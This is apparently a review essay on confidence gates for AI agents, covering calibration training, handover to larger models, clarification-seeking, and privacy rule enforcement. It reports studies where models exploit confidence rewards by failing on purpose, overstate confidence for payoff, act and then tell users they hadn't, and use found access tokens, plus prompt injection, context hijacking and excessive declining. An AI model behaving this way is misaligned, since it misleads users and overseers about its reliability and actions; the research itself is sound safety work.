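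Tan and colleagues tested both weights on factual questions with some of the source material removed. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 43% on medium questions and 21% on hard ones. Accuracy was 42% and 20% with a weight of 1, but 23% and 10% with a weight of 2. In some responses, models trained on rewards with this loophole wrote "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0. They gave up even on questions they could have answered, though a user might welcome that when a model can't answer. On one set of maths questions, a weight of 2 barely reduced accuracy, so an incentive to fail doesn't always lead a model to do so.

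### Training on the outcome of the whole run

Most earlier work on training models to report confidence rewarded them when their confidence matched the correctness of a single answer or step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used the outcome of the whole run instead, because a task can have many valid paths and it is often unclear whether one step was right. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, estimated the run's chance of success with each action. Each estimate was compared with a value Y, which was 1 for every step if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

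Hathidara first trained the agent offline, on recorded runs from three simulated environments. The table gives the AUROC of the agent's confidence before and after training. The last two columns show how well step number and output length alone predict a run's success, and how well the trained confidence predicts it after controlling for those two factors.

| Environment | Before | After | Step number and length alone | After, without those factors |
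|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failed run. In two of the three environments, a predictor that used only the step number beat the trained agent's confidence. Training still added something, since the untrained agent's confidence was close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.53, without factors such as step number. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they depend on only about 20 successes.

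In online training, the agent learned from its own new runs in ALFWorld. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward used. Much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

One version of the reward included a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to stop the estimates from collapsing to 0 or 1. Even a small addition like this can make a proper scoring rule reward inaccurate confidence. With the bonus, an agent whose chance of success is p does best to state (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p, which is about 19% when the true chance is 6%. The agent trained this way stated 16% on average.

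The first three steps are a fairer test of discrimination because the step number alone does no better than chance there. Online training raised the AUROC for these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent, trained only to write its confidence in the right format, scored 0.71 and 47% on the same measures.

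The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC of the agent's early confidence was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no detectable gain. At most 20 tasks had both kinds of attempt, so he could have missed a small improvement. In TextWorld, early confidence got better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, but he couldn't tell whether the calibration reward or better formatting was responsible.

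A gate could use this kind of confidence to hand a difficult task to the user at the start. It would be less useful for catching an occasional mistake, such as picking the wrong Anna, on a task the agent usually gets right. Over whole runs, the trained agent was also overconfident when its stated confidence was highest, which is when a gate with a high threshold would let it act.

### Why a gate can reward overstatement

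A proper scoring rule favours honesty only if the stated confidence has no other effect on the agent's reward. A confidence threshold creates such an effect, because the stated confidence determines whether the action runs. A short derivation with invented payoffs shows the size of the problem.

Suppose the gate runs any action with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, and the agent's true probability of success is 0.6. A successful action earns 1, while asking or failing earns 0. Training also subtracts w times the Brier score, (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong. Assume the trainer learns whether each proposed action was right even when the agent asked instead of acting, so the Brier score always applies.

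| Stated confidence | Gate's response | Expected earnings | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | asks | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | runs the action | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Overstating gains 0.6 and adds 0.09 to the Brier score, so truthful reporting scores better only if the weight w is above about 6.7. In general, w must exceed p/(0.9 − p)², which is 80 for a true probability of 0.8 and 8,900 for 0.89. No fixed weight deters every overstatement, because as p approaches the threshold, the overstatement gets smaller and the weight needed to deter it grows without limit.

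A high weight also restores the incentive to fail deliberately. When w is 6.7, an honest agent with a 60% chance of success expects to lose 1.6, but it loses nothing if it proposes an action that is sure to be wrong and reports 0% confidence.

### Penalties that match the threshold

A better remedy is to charge the agent for failed actions. If the threshold is t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a threshold of 0.9. Running an action is then worth

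p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so the agent gains from running exactly those actions that the gate should allow. With a true probability of 0.6, overstating now loses 3, and no Brier score is needed to deter it.

The penalty corresponds to what a mistake costs the user. With a perfect reviewer, a 50-cent question and a $5 mistake, the cost formula gave a threshold of 90%. Compared with asking, a correct action saves her 50 cents and a wrong one costs her an extra $4.50, nine times as much. The original payoffs rewarded overstatement because they left out her loss. If an agent's actions carry different losses, they need different penalties. For a $500 mistake, the penalty would be 999.

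In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed the same penalty for tests of language models. The instructions would state a confidence target t, and a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t). The model decides whether to answer without reporting its confidence as a number, and they call doing this well at every target "behavioral calibration". They argue that a single model can be best at all targets only if the instructions state which one applies. Similarly, an agent that decided for itself when to ask could not be best at every threshold if the gate's threshold were secret.

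This penalty trains the agent to state a confidence on the correct side of the threshold, but not necessarily an accurate one, because the agent asks a question whether it states 0.1 or 0.6. Users with different thresholds need the stated confidence to be accurate. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds can produce a reward that favours stating the exact probability. One choice of weights gives the reward for success combined with a Brier score of weight 1.

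That combined reward can also deal with the gate by crediting every correct proposal, whether or not it runs. The gate then has no effect on the reward, so the agent gains nothing by overstating its confidence or failing on purpose. But this method requires someone to find out whether the actions the gate stopped would have been right, while the penalty requires only the outcomes of actions that ran.

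### Training a model to follow a stated target

An earlier attempt to train one model on many confidence targets failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

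Suppose two attempts are right and two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1 with a target of 0.5, and 1, 1, −9 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the division, both groups become 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty disappears. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, which left the model with little information about the target.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1 and can make training unstable. With these changes, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest from 68% to 81%.

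The right incentive can't make up for a model's poor ability to judge whether its answers are correct. An accuracy of 81% is still well short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA, where even a larger version of the model answered only 8% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points.

The tests also stopped below the confidence levels that costly actions require. If asking a question costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $50, an agent needs 99% confidence to act without asking, but He and colleagues trained on targets up to 90% and tested up to 95%. For comparison, they tested a model trained to state its confidence under the combined reward for success and calibration. It stated only multiples of 10%, so a gate using its numbers would have treated 95% and 99% thresholds the same.

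### Whether models overstate in practice

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gave a language model a reason to overstate its chance of success. The model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if it then fails. Before each task, the prompt gave the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and the model chose which of the two to report. It reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where the true chance was 15%, and on as many as 86% of them when the prompt was worded differently. It reported 15% on only about 2% of the tasks where the true chance was 85%.

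The game had two rounds, so an agent that failed could lose the user's trust and the second fee. That deterred some overstatement, but not all. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be a stable outcome of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, and the agent could overstate without hurting its reputation.

They also tried real maths questions with the open model gpt-oss-120b, without telling it its chance of success. When they asked directly for its confidence, its average stated confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy. In the game, the gap rose to 19 points. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy dropped from 87% to 74%, so errors would have made up twice the share of answers let through by a gate with that threshold.

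The stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the game, and recalibration can't fix that. In the game with known probabilities, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who trusted the false reports lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could have recovered less than a third of that loss.

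The model overstated its confidence when a prompt described it as strategic, told it to maximise its own payoff and said its report need not be true. The experiment therefore shows that a model can act on the incentive when a prompt spells it out, but not that training would produce the same behaviour. No published study appears to have trained an agent behind a confidence gate and measured whether it learned to overstate. The closest training evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, whose models exploited a confidence reward by failing on purpose. They also found overconfidence in models trained for correctness alone, but that is a different problem because those models earned no reward for overstating.

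A developer could test whether an agent overstates its confidence by comparing what it reports when the number determines whether an action runs with what it reports on the same tasks when the number has no effect. Hostile text in the material an agent reads could also distort its stated confidence, so whether a serious action runs shouldn't depend on that number alone.

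## Tests of agents that stop, ask or defer when unsure

Bouchard and Chauhan caution that their tests of confidence scores on finished runs can't show whether acting on a score during a run would have stopped a harmful action. Other researchers have tested agents that hand over to a larger model, ask the user or give up when unsure. Tests of handing over mostly measure cost and task success, and tests of asking measure whether the agent asks at the right times. Few of either kind measure harm, and those that do use simulated tools or sandboxes.

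### Handing over to a larger model

KnowNo's robots asked a person for help when they were unsure, whereas in *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) a small, cheap model defers to a larger one. The small model proposes each action, and software calculates an uncertainty score from the token probabilities of the action's text alone. If the score is above a threshold, the large model assesses the situation from scratch and chooses the action, which then runs without further checks. In a preliminary test on 2,411 steps, scoring the action gave an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for scoring the reasoning before it.

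Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to fit a budget of about five calls to the large model per run. They recorded the small model's scores in 100 practice runs and picked the value that would have produced that many calls. They then tested the agents on 400 runs of household chores in ALFWorld and 200 runs of MiniGrid, a game in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door. The results given here are for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

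| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9 | 85.5% |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | $14 | 93.0% |
| Large model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16 | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | $45 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, handing the uncertain steps (about 15% of the total) to the large model matched that model's success rate at about a third of the cost. In MiniGrid, the success rate was 4 points below the large model's. Most of the improvement came from using the large model at all, since calling it at random steps gave 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained in ALFWorld. The other 3.8 points could be due to chance for this pair of models, but handing over uncertain steps worked better than handing over random ones with every pair that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried.

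Handovers in ALFWorld tended to come late, because the small model became less certain as a failing run went on. A late handover can still rescue a simulated chore, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a handover from a small model to a large one that lasts for the rest of the task. The tests used OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, with four small open models and Claude Opus 5 as the large model. Software compares the small model's internal activations with those from earlier successful and failed runs, and the closer they are to the failures, the higher the uncertainty score. It checks once before the task starts and again at each action. The large model takes over immediately after the first action that scores above the threshold, so the doubtful action may already have taken effect.

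Here too the developer sets a budget, which is the share of tasks to hand over. If she wants to hand over 60% of tasks, including 20% before they start, the later check must hand over half of the remaining 80%. Software sets both thresholds at the levels that would have produced these shares on practice tasks. For the later check, it uses the highest score in each practice run, because a single high score is enough to trigger a handover. These thresholds control spending and, unlike the threshold in the cost formula, don't depend on how much a mistake would cost the user.

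| Small model | Tasks handed over | Success alone | With random handover | With LEASH | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | $0.36 |

Claude Opus 5 alone succeeded on 72.9% of the tasks at $0.51 per task, so the best combination matched it at 19% lower cost. The timing of the handover explains only part of this result. After a handover, the small model keeps monitoring the task, and if the small model's uncertainty is high, Opus has to discard its own next action and generate a new one. Without this check, the Qwen3.5 combination succeeded on 67.9% of tasks, so the check accounts for about half of that combination's 12-point lead over random handover.

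The score at each action had an AUROC of only 0.58 and 0.61 for the two models that Wang and colleagues report. That was enough to save money on a benchmark, where a missed handover results in one failed task, but the score would be a poor basis for deciding which payments to let through.

### Whether the larger model is a safe choice

Small and large models often struggle with the same tasks. The small model's later check was triggered at least once in 31 of the tasks that LEASH handed over. Opus working alone failed 48% of those 31 tasks and 26% of the other tasks handed over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score estimates the small model's risk of failure, not how much better the large model would do.

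This affects Shaikh's threshold for handing a task to the large model, h − q/L, where h is the large model's accuracy, q is the cost of a handover and L is the cost of a mistake. If a handover costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $5, Opus's average accuracy of 73% gives a threshold of 63%, but its 52% accuracy on the 31 difficult tasks gives 42%. A developer who used the average would hand over some difficult tasks that the small model was more likely than Opus to get right.

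A model that is better at completing tasks may be no better at stopping when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of sandboxed tasks. An agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. GPT-5.2, the large model in the ReDAct results above, did so in 43%.

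On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but declined only 59% of those they should have declined. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining. A gate that escalates to a larger model should therefore also check the larger model's action, rather than run it automatically as ReDAct does.

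### Telling agents to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) measured safety directly, though only in simulation. It tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a door lock. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all her Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

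Bonagiri and colleagues compared a standard prompt with one that allowed the agent to quit at any time and a stricter one that required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences for any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. The agents had no numerical confidence score or threshold. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that was allowed but not required to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. Under the strict prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

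Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the standard prompt with the strict one for four of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
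| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Across all 12 models, the strict prompt raised safety by an average of 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17.

Helpfulness scores fell very little, but they don't measure how much users got done. Under the grading rules, an agent that rightly quits a risky task can earn 3 out of 3 for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, even though the task is unfinished. Every scenario also contains a hazard, so the test doesn't measure how often the strict prompt would make an agent abandon harmless work. The harm is only described in text, which the same model wrote and graded. The results are good evidence that some models respond to a clear instruction to stop, but weaker evidence about how much harm this would prevent with real tools.

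*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, a 2026 review, reports that some studies measure when agents stop and others measure what agents change outside the scope of their task, but none measures both.

### Asking about an incomplete request

When an agent lacks information that the user can supply, asking is usually better than quitting. But a single confidence score doesn't show whether the user can supply it. An agent buying a shirt may be unsure because many shirts match the description or because the user never mentioned a colour, and it needs to ask only in the second case.

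In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate, at each step, their confidence that the action would help and their uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score ran from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details, and the agent had to ask for clarification if it was 0.5 or above.

He tested five models on 100 shopping tasks and 100 household chores. He removed details from half of these tasks, such as a colour or the object to be moved. If an agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full request. Agents in the two comparison groups could also ask, but reported only their confidence in the action. Only one of these groups saw its earlier confidence reports at later steps.

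The F1 score in the next table combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. A perfect score is 1. The last column is the average success rate on these two sets of tasks and three ordinary sets.

| What the agent reports | F1, shopping | F1, chores | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, not shown again | 0.18 | 0.39 | 28.6% |
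| Confidence, shown at later steps | 0.21 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
| Confidence and request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 | 27.0% |

Agents asked clearly better questions when they reported request uncertainty than when they reported confidence alone. But because half the task requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would get an F1 score of about 0.67. Agents reporting request uncertainty barely beat that score on chores and fell below it on shopping. However, F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly. On chores, these agents correctly decided whether to ask 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for always asking.

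The best threshold also varied by model. With a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked on 4% of the incomplete chores and DeepSeek-v3.2 on 98%.

Better questions revealed the missing details but didn't raise task success. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Average success fell by only 1.6 points, but some models' results changed more. DeepSeek's success on chores dropped from 54% to 23%, while GLM-4.7's rose from 65% to 69%. The study doesn't measure harm, so buying the wrong shirt counts the same as buying nothing.

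### Too few questions and too many

Newer agents still ask too little about what only the user knows. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone on tasks with missing details, some of which are in the user's history and some of which only the user can provide. By default, the best agent obtained 44.3% of the details it could get only by asking.

Many of the questions that agents do ask are useless. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents carrying out tasks for simulated users asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

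Users' answers can also mislead the agent. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All the simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. About 9% of answers conflicted with the task, and runs with those answers averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. Real users may answer differently, but they too can be wrong about what a website contains.

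Making agents more willing to ask won't fix this. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used matched cases to show that models can recognise when they need clarification and still ask for it when they have good grounds to act. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the agent asks only if the answer is likely to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next tool calls. For example, the agent could ask "Which Anna?" if the user knows three Annas and hasn't given a surname.

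### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A developer might simply write the threshold into the agent's instructions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with four models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts. They told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100, and otherwise to pass the question to an all-knowing model. The test covered answers rather than actions, so mistakes had no consequences.

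GPT-4o passed on more questions as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it passed half the time at a threshold of about 46%. In the fitted model, when it was 95% confident, it passed half the time at a threshold of about 73%. The gap between confidence and threshold shrinks from 34 points to 22, so a developer couldn't correct it by adding a fixed amount to the threshold.

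Given the same instruction, Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, passed fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction, however, it passed more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that an internal confidence signal helps cause the decision to answer or decline. In a related test, they let Gemma decline questions but gave it no threshold for doing so. When they altered the activations associated with confidence, Gemma declined 67% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7% at the high-confidence extreme. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59% to 54%. Confidence can therefore strongly affect what a model does even when it is not a good guide to whether the model is right.

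In these tests too, caution led to far fewer correct answers. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, and was falsely warned that some questions had no correct answer, it declined 57% of the questions. It got 69% of the rest right, but its total number of correct answers fell from 637 to 300.

### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold can't stop an agent that is confidently wrong. If the agent is 99% confident that it should approve a duplicate invoice, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% won't block the approval.

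Agents sometimes continue even when they have the information that should make them stop. In some *AgentAbstain* tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the run. In 74% of failures to stop on these tasks, the agent had already received the crucial information from a tool but continued anyway. In another case, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

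Agents were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only required a report. They correctly declined 59% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of the report-only tasks, so a developer who wants more caution with consequential actions must build it into the gate. The gate also needs its own record of what ran, because in 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it acted and then told the user it hadn't.

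Sometimes only luck prevented harm, as when three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed because the simulated account didn't have enough money. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) draws on tests of agents that use phones to argue that a harmless outcome is evidence of safety only if the agent could have caused harm and chose not to.

A check that doesn't use confidence can catch some mistakes even when the agent is confident. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tests a gate that blocks an action if a required input is missing, if the agent can't verify something the action depends on, or if nobody has approved a serious commitment. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus" without the amount the payroll tool needs, the gate asks for it, even if the agent is certain that $500 is right. In 144 simulated scenarios, the gate blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions,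 while 75% to 92% of authorised tasks remained usable.

### Doing the wrong thing well

An agent can also carry out a request correctly and still produce a result the user would never have wanted. Suppose a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session is in a 40 °C hot tub, but according to her client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has the right person, date and session, so it could truthfully report high confidence that the booking will go through.

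In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks of this kind, each with a safe version, such as the same session at 32 °C. They counted harmful bookings from the logs of a sandboxed website, so the count didn't depend on a model's judgement, although no real person was at risk. General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. The models completed at least 92% of the safe versions.

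These agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact. Depending on the model, the agent's reasoning mentioned the conflict in 50% to 87% of the harmful runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, but the agent still confirmed the booking. The researchers didn't measure confidence, so their results don't show how many bookings a confidence threshold would have stopped. But a score for whether the agent can complete a request wouldn't necessarily fall when the request is dangerous.

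Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less overall. In three of the five set-ups with these models, the agents completed only 24% to 66% of the matching safe tasks. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-6.1-sol ran out of steps in 93% of the dangerous tasks instead of declining them. At its low setting, it balanced safety and task completion better than any other model tested, completing 84% of the safe tasks and making the harmful booking in 3.6% of the dangerous ones.

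Harmful bookings by the general-purpose models fell sharply, to between 1% and 22%, when the user's instruction included a sentence mentioning both the pregnancy and the water temperature. The same sentence was much less effective when the agent read it on the screen. A user can only warn the agent about a danger she already knows of, and some agents still made the booking after reading the warning.

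## How users state privacy rules and how software enforces them

Software can enforce a user's privacy rule even when the agent is confidently wrong, but only if the rule specifies which disclosures she allows. Whether she allows a disclosure depends on who receives the information as well as how secret it is. A tenant may be happy to show her landlord proof of income, but she would be angry if he passed it on to her colleagues.

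*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Under this theory, called contextual integrity, a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, such as health care, education or the workplace. A patient who describes her symptoms to her doctor therefore keeps her privacy, even though the symptoms are no longer secret.

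Five parameters describe an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* explains the transmission principle as the condition that governs the flow. A promise of confidentiality is one example. Nissenbaum argues that nobody can judge a flow until all five parameters are specified. For instance, a street camera removes the condition of reciprocity, because people can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching them through a camera. Defenders who say that any passer-by could see the same people leave out this change.

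### One rule in five parts

The assistant that pays the user's bills also tells colleagues when she is free. Her rule for this has the following parts.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | the agent, on the user's behalf |
| Recipient | a colleague |
| Subject | the user |
| Type of information | the hours when she is free |
| Transmission principle | only in reply to a request for a meeting |

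If any part changes, the rule no longer covers the disclosure. A sales caller is a different recipient. "Oncology, 2 p.m." is a different type of information, though it comes from the same calendar. If a colleague shares his calendar with her, his free hours have a different subject.

She can then make her rules stricter where a disclosure would do more harm.

| Type of information | Recipient | What the gate does |
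|---|---|---|
| Free hours | colleagues arranging a meeting | runs the action |
| Home address | anyone | asks her each time |
| Medical details | anyone | blocks the action |

Couriers and plumbers need a user's address, so a complete ban on sharing it would be impractical, but the user can't take it back once a stranger has it. In September 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Muse, Meta's assistant, had given out one user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites this case as one of the dangers of agents.

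A user's ban on sharing medical details is easy to state, but it applies to every recipient, so the agent couldn't fill in a form for her own doctor. She could add an exception for doctors, but then the software would have to work out who is a doctor, and an attacker could pretend to be one.

Permitted information can also reveal forbidden information. If the user is never free on Tuesdays at 2 p.m. and her email signature for that day includes her clinic's address, a colleague could guess that she is at the clinic then. Nissenbaum asks whether norms for the original data are sufficient for what people can infer from it. In this case, a rule that covers only free hours is not sufficient.

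### From the user's wording to a working check

Many agents apply the same rules to everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a user who books through a specialist travel service and be too loose for one who never wants to share her passport details. They surveyed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let each user have her own rules, and followed the rules through three stages.

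In the first stage, specification, the user states what she wants, for example "Ask me before you give anyone my address". In the second, derivation, the system converts this into an internal rule, such as a condition on every outgoing message that contains the address. In the third, enforcement, software checks each proposed action against the rule. A mistake at any stage can let the agent share the address without asking her.

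The survey found four main ways for users to state a rule. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Systems | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 6 | "Ask me before you give anyone my address" | needs interpretation |
| Fixed choices | 5 | Sending email: always, once or never | can't distinguish a colleague from a stranger |
| Structured rules | 2 | Allow email if the recipient is on this list | the user has to learn a notation |
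| Information labels | 3 | Clinic letters are private | often lets the user label only her own request |

One system appears twice in the table because it accepts both plain language and fixed choices. Another lets users write any program as a rule. The remaining five don't let users state rules, and instead have a model predict suitable ones from the user's request and other context.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give a reason for predicting rules case by case. Deleting an email may be right if the user is clearing out junk but wrong if the message matters, so a permanent rule about deletion will sometimes be wrong. But a predicted rule is a model's estimate of what the user wants, and the user may never see it.

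Of the 21 systems, 12 enforce rules deterministically, using ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Others use a second model to judge whether an action breaks a rule, or have a model write new checking code for each task. Michael and Roesner don't count either method as deterministic, because planted text could still influence the model.

### Instructions compared with enforced rules

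The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the agent's instructions. The model then reads the rule together with the user's request, her emails and any web pages it has opened. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) explains that everything in this context can influence the next action, so an instruction makes a forbidden disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Text that an attacker has planted in an email enters the same context and can make the disclosure more likely.

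Code outside the model applies an enforced rule by refusing to run any tool call that breaks it, whatever reasoning led to the call. For example, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user's "deny" rule blocks a tool in every mode, including the one that skips permission requests.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested both kinds of rule on coding agents. He put a 278-word file of rules in each software project and turned off the agents' own permission prompts. He also tempted three of the agents to do something forbidden, for example by leaving a powerful access token next to an expired one. In some runs, a gate with no model in it stood between the agent and the service.

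With the gate in place, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked them all. With no gate and a neutral file as long as the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused 3 of those.

The gate clearly worked, but the experiment doesn't show how much the rules file helped. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file were never tested without the gate, and attempts were too rare to compare. One result suggests that the file mattered. An agent based on a DeepSeek model used an access token it had found in all 5 runs without the file, but the token never reached the service in 5 runs with it. A user therefore has good reason to use both a rules file and a gate, since the file may prevent some attempts and the gate stops the rest.

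### AirGapAgent: withholding data from the agent

The surest way to stop an agent from disclosing something is not to give it the information. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, do this with two language models. The first reads the user's task, her data and her privacy directive, which is a plain-language rule such as "only share name and minimal information with the third-party". It picks out the data the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. In symbols, its answer is

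A(q, t, M(t, U))

where U is all the user's data, t is her task, q is the outside party's question, M is the model that selects the data and A is the model that answers. The question q goes to A but never to M, so nothing the outside party writes can enlarge the selection.

AirGapAgent protects against context hijacking, in which someone invents a situation to make a disclosure seem proper. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table, and the person at the other end claims there is an emergency and asks for the user's medical history. A single model that holds all the user's data may be fooled into disclosing it. With AirGapAgent, the model in the conversation has only the user's name, phone number and perhaps a peanut allergy, so it can't disclose the medical history. In one test, hijacking reduced the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%,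 while AirGapAgent protected 97%.

The separation between the models is strict, but the selection depends on the first model's judgement. If that model wrongly includes the medical history, an attacker can still get it. The task stalls if the model leaves out something necessary, such as exercise habits that a doctor might need to know about but the original request didn't mention. The system can then ask the user to release that item, and she has to decide whether the request is genuine.

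Bagdasarian and colleagues tested a simple case, using invented profiles with 26 labelled fields and one question at a time. A real mailbox is harder to divide up because one email may contain both the booking reference that the restaurant needs and a remark about the user's health.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the data where it is and restrict what the agent can do with it. Their rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, which are the details of the call, such as an email's recipient and text. Two rules for the assistant might be

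allow send_email when the recipient is in [Ben, Chloe]

forbid send_email when the text matches "diabetes" or "insulin"

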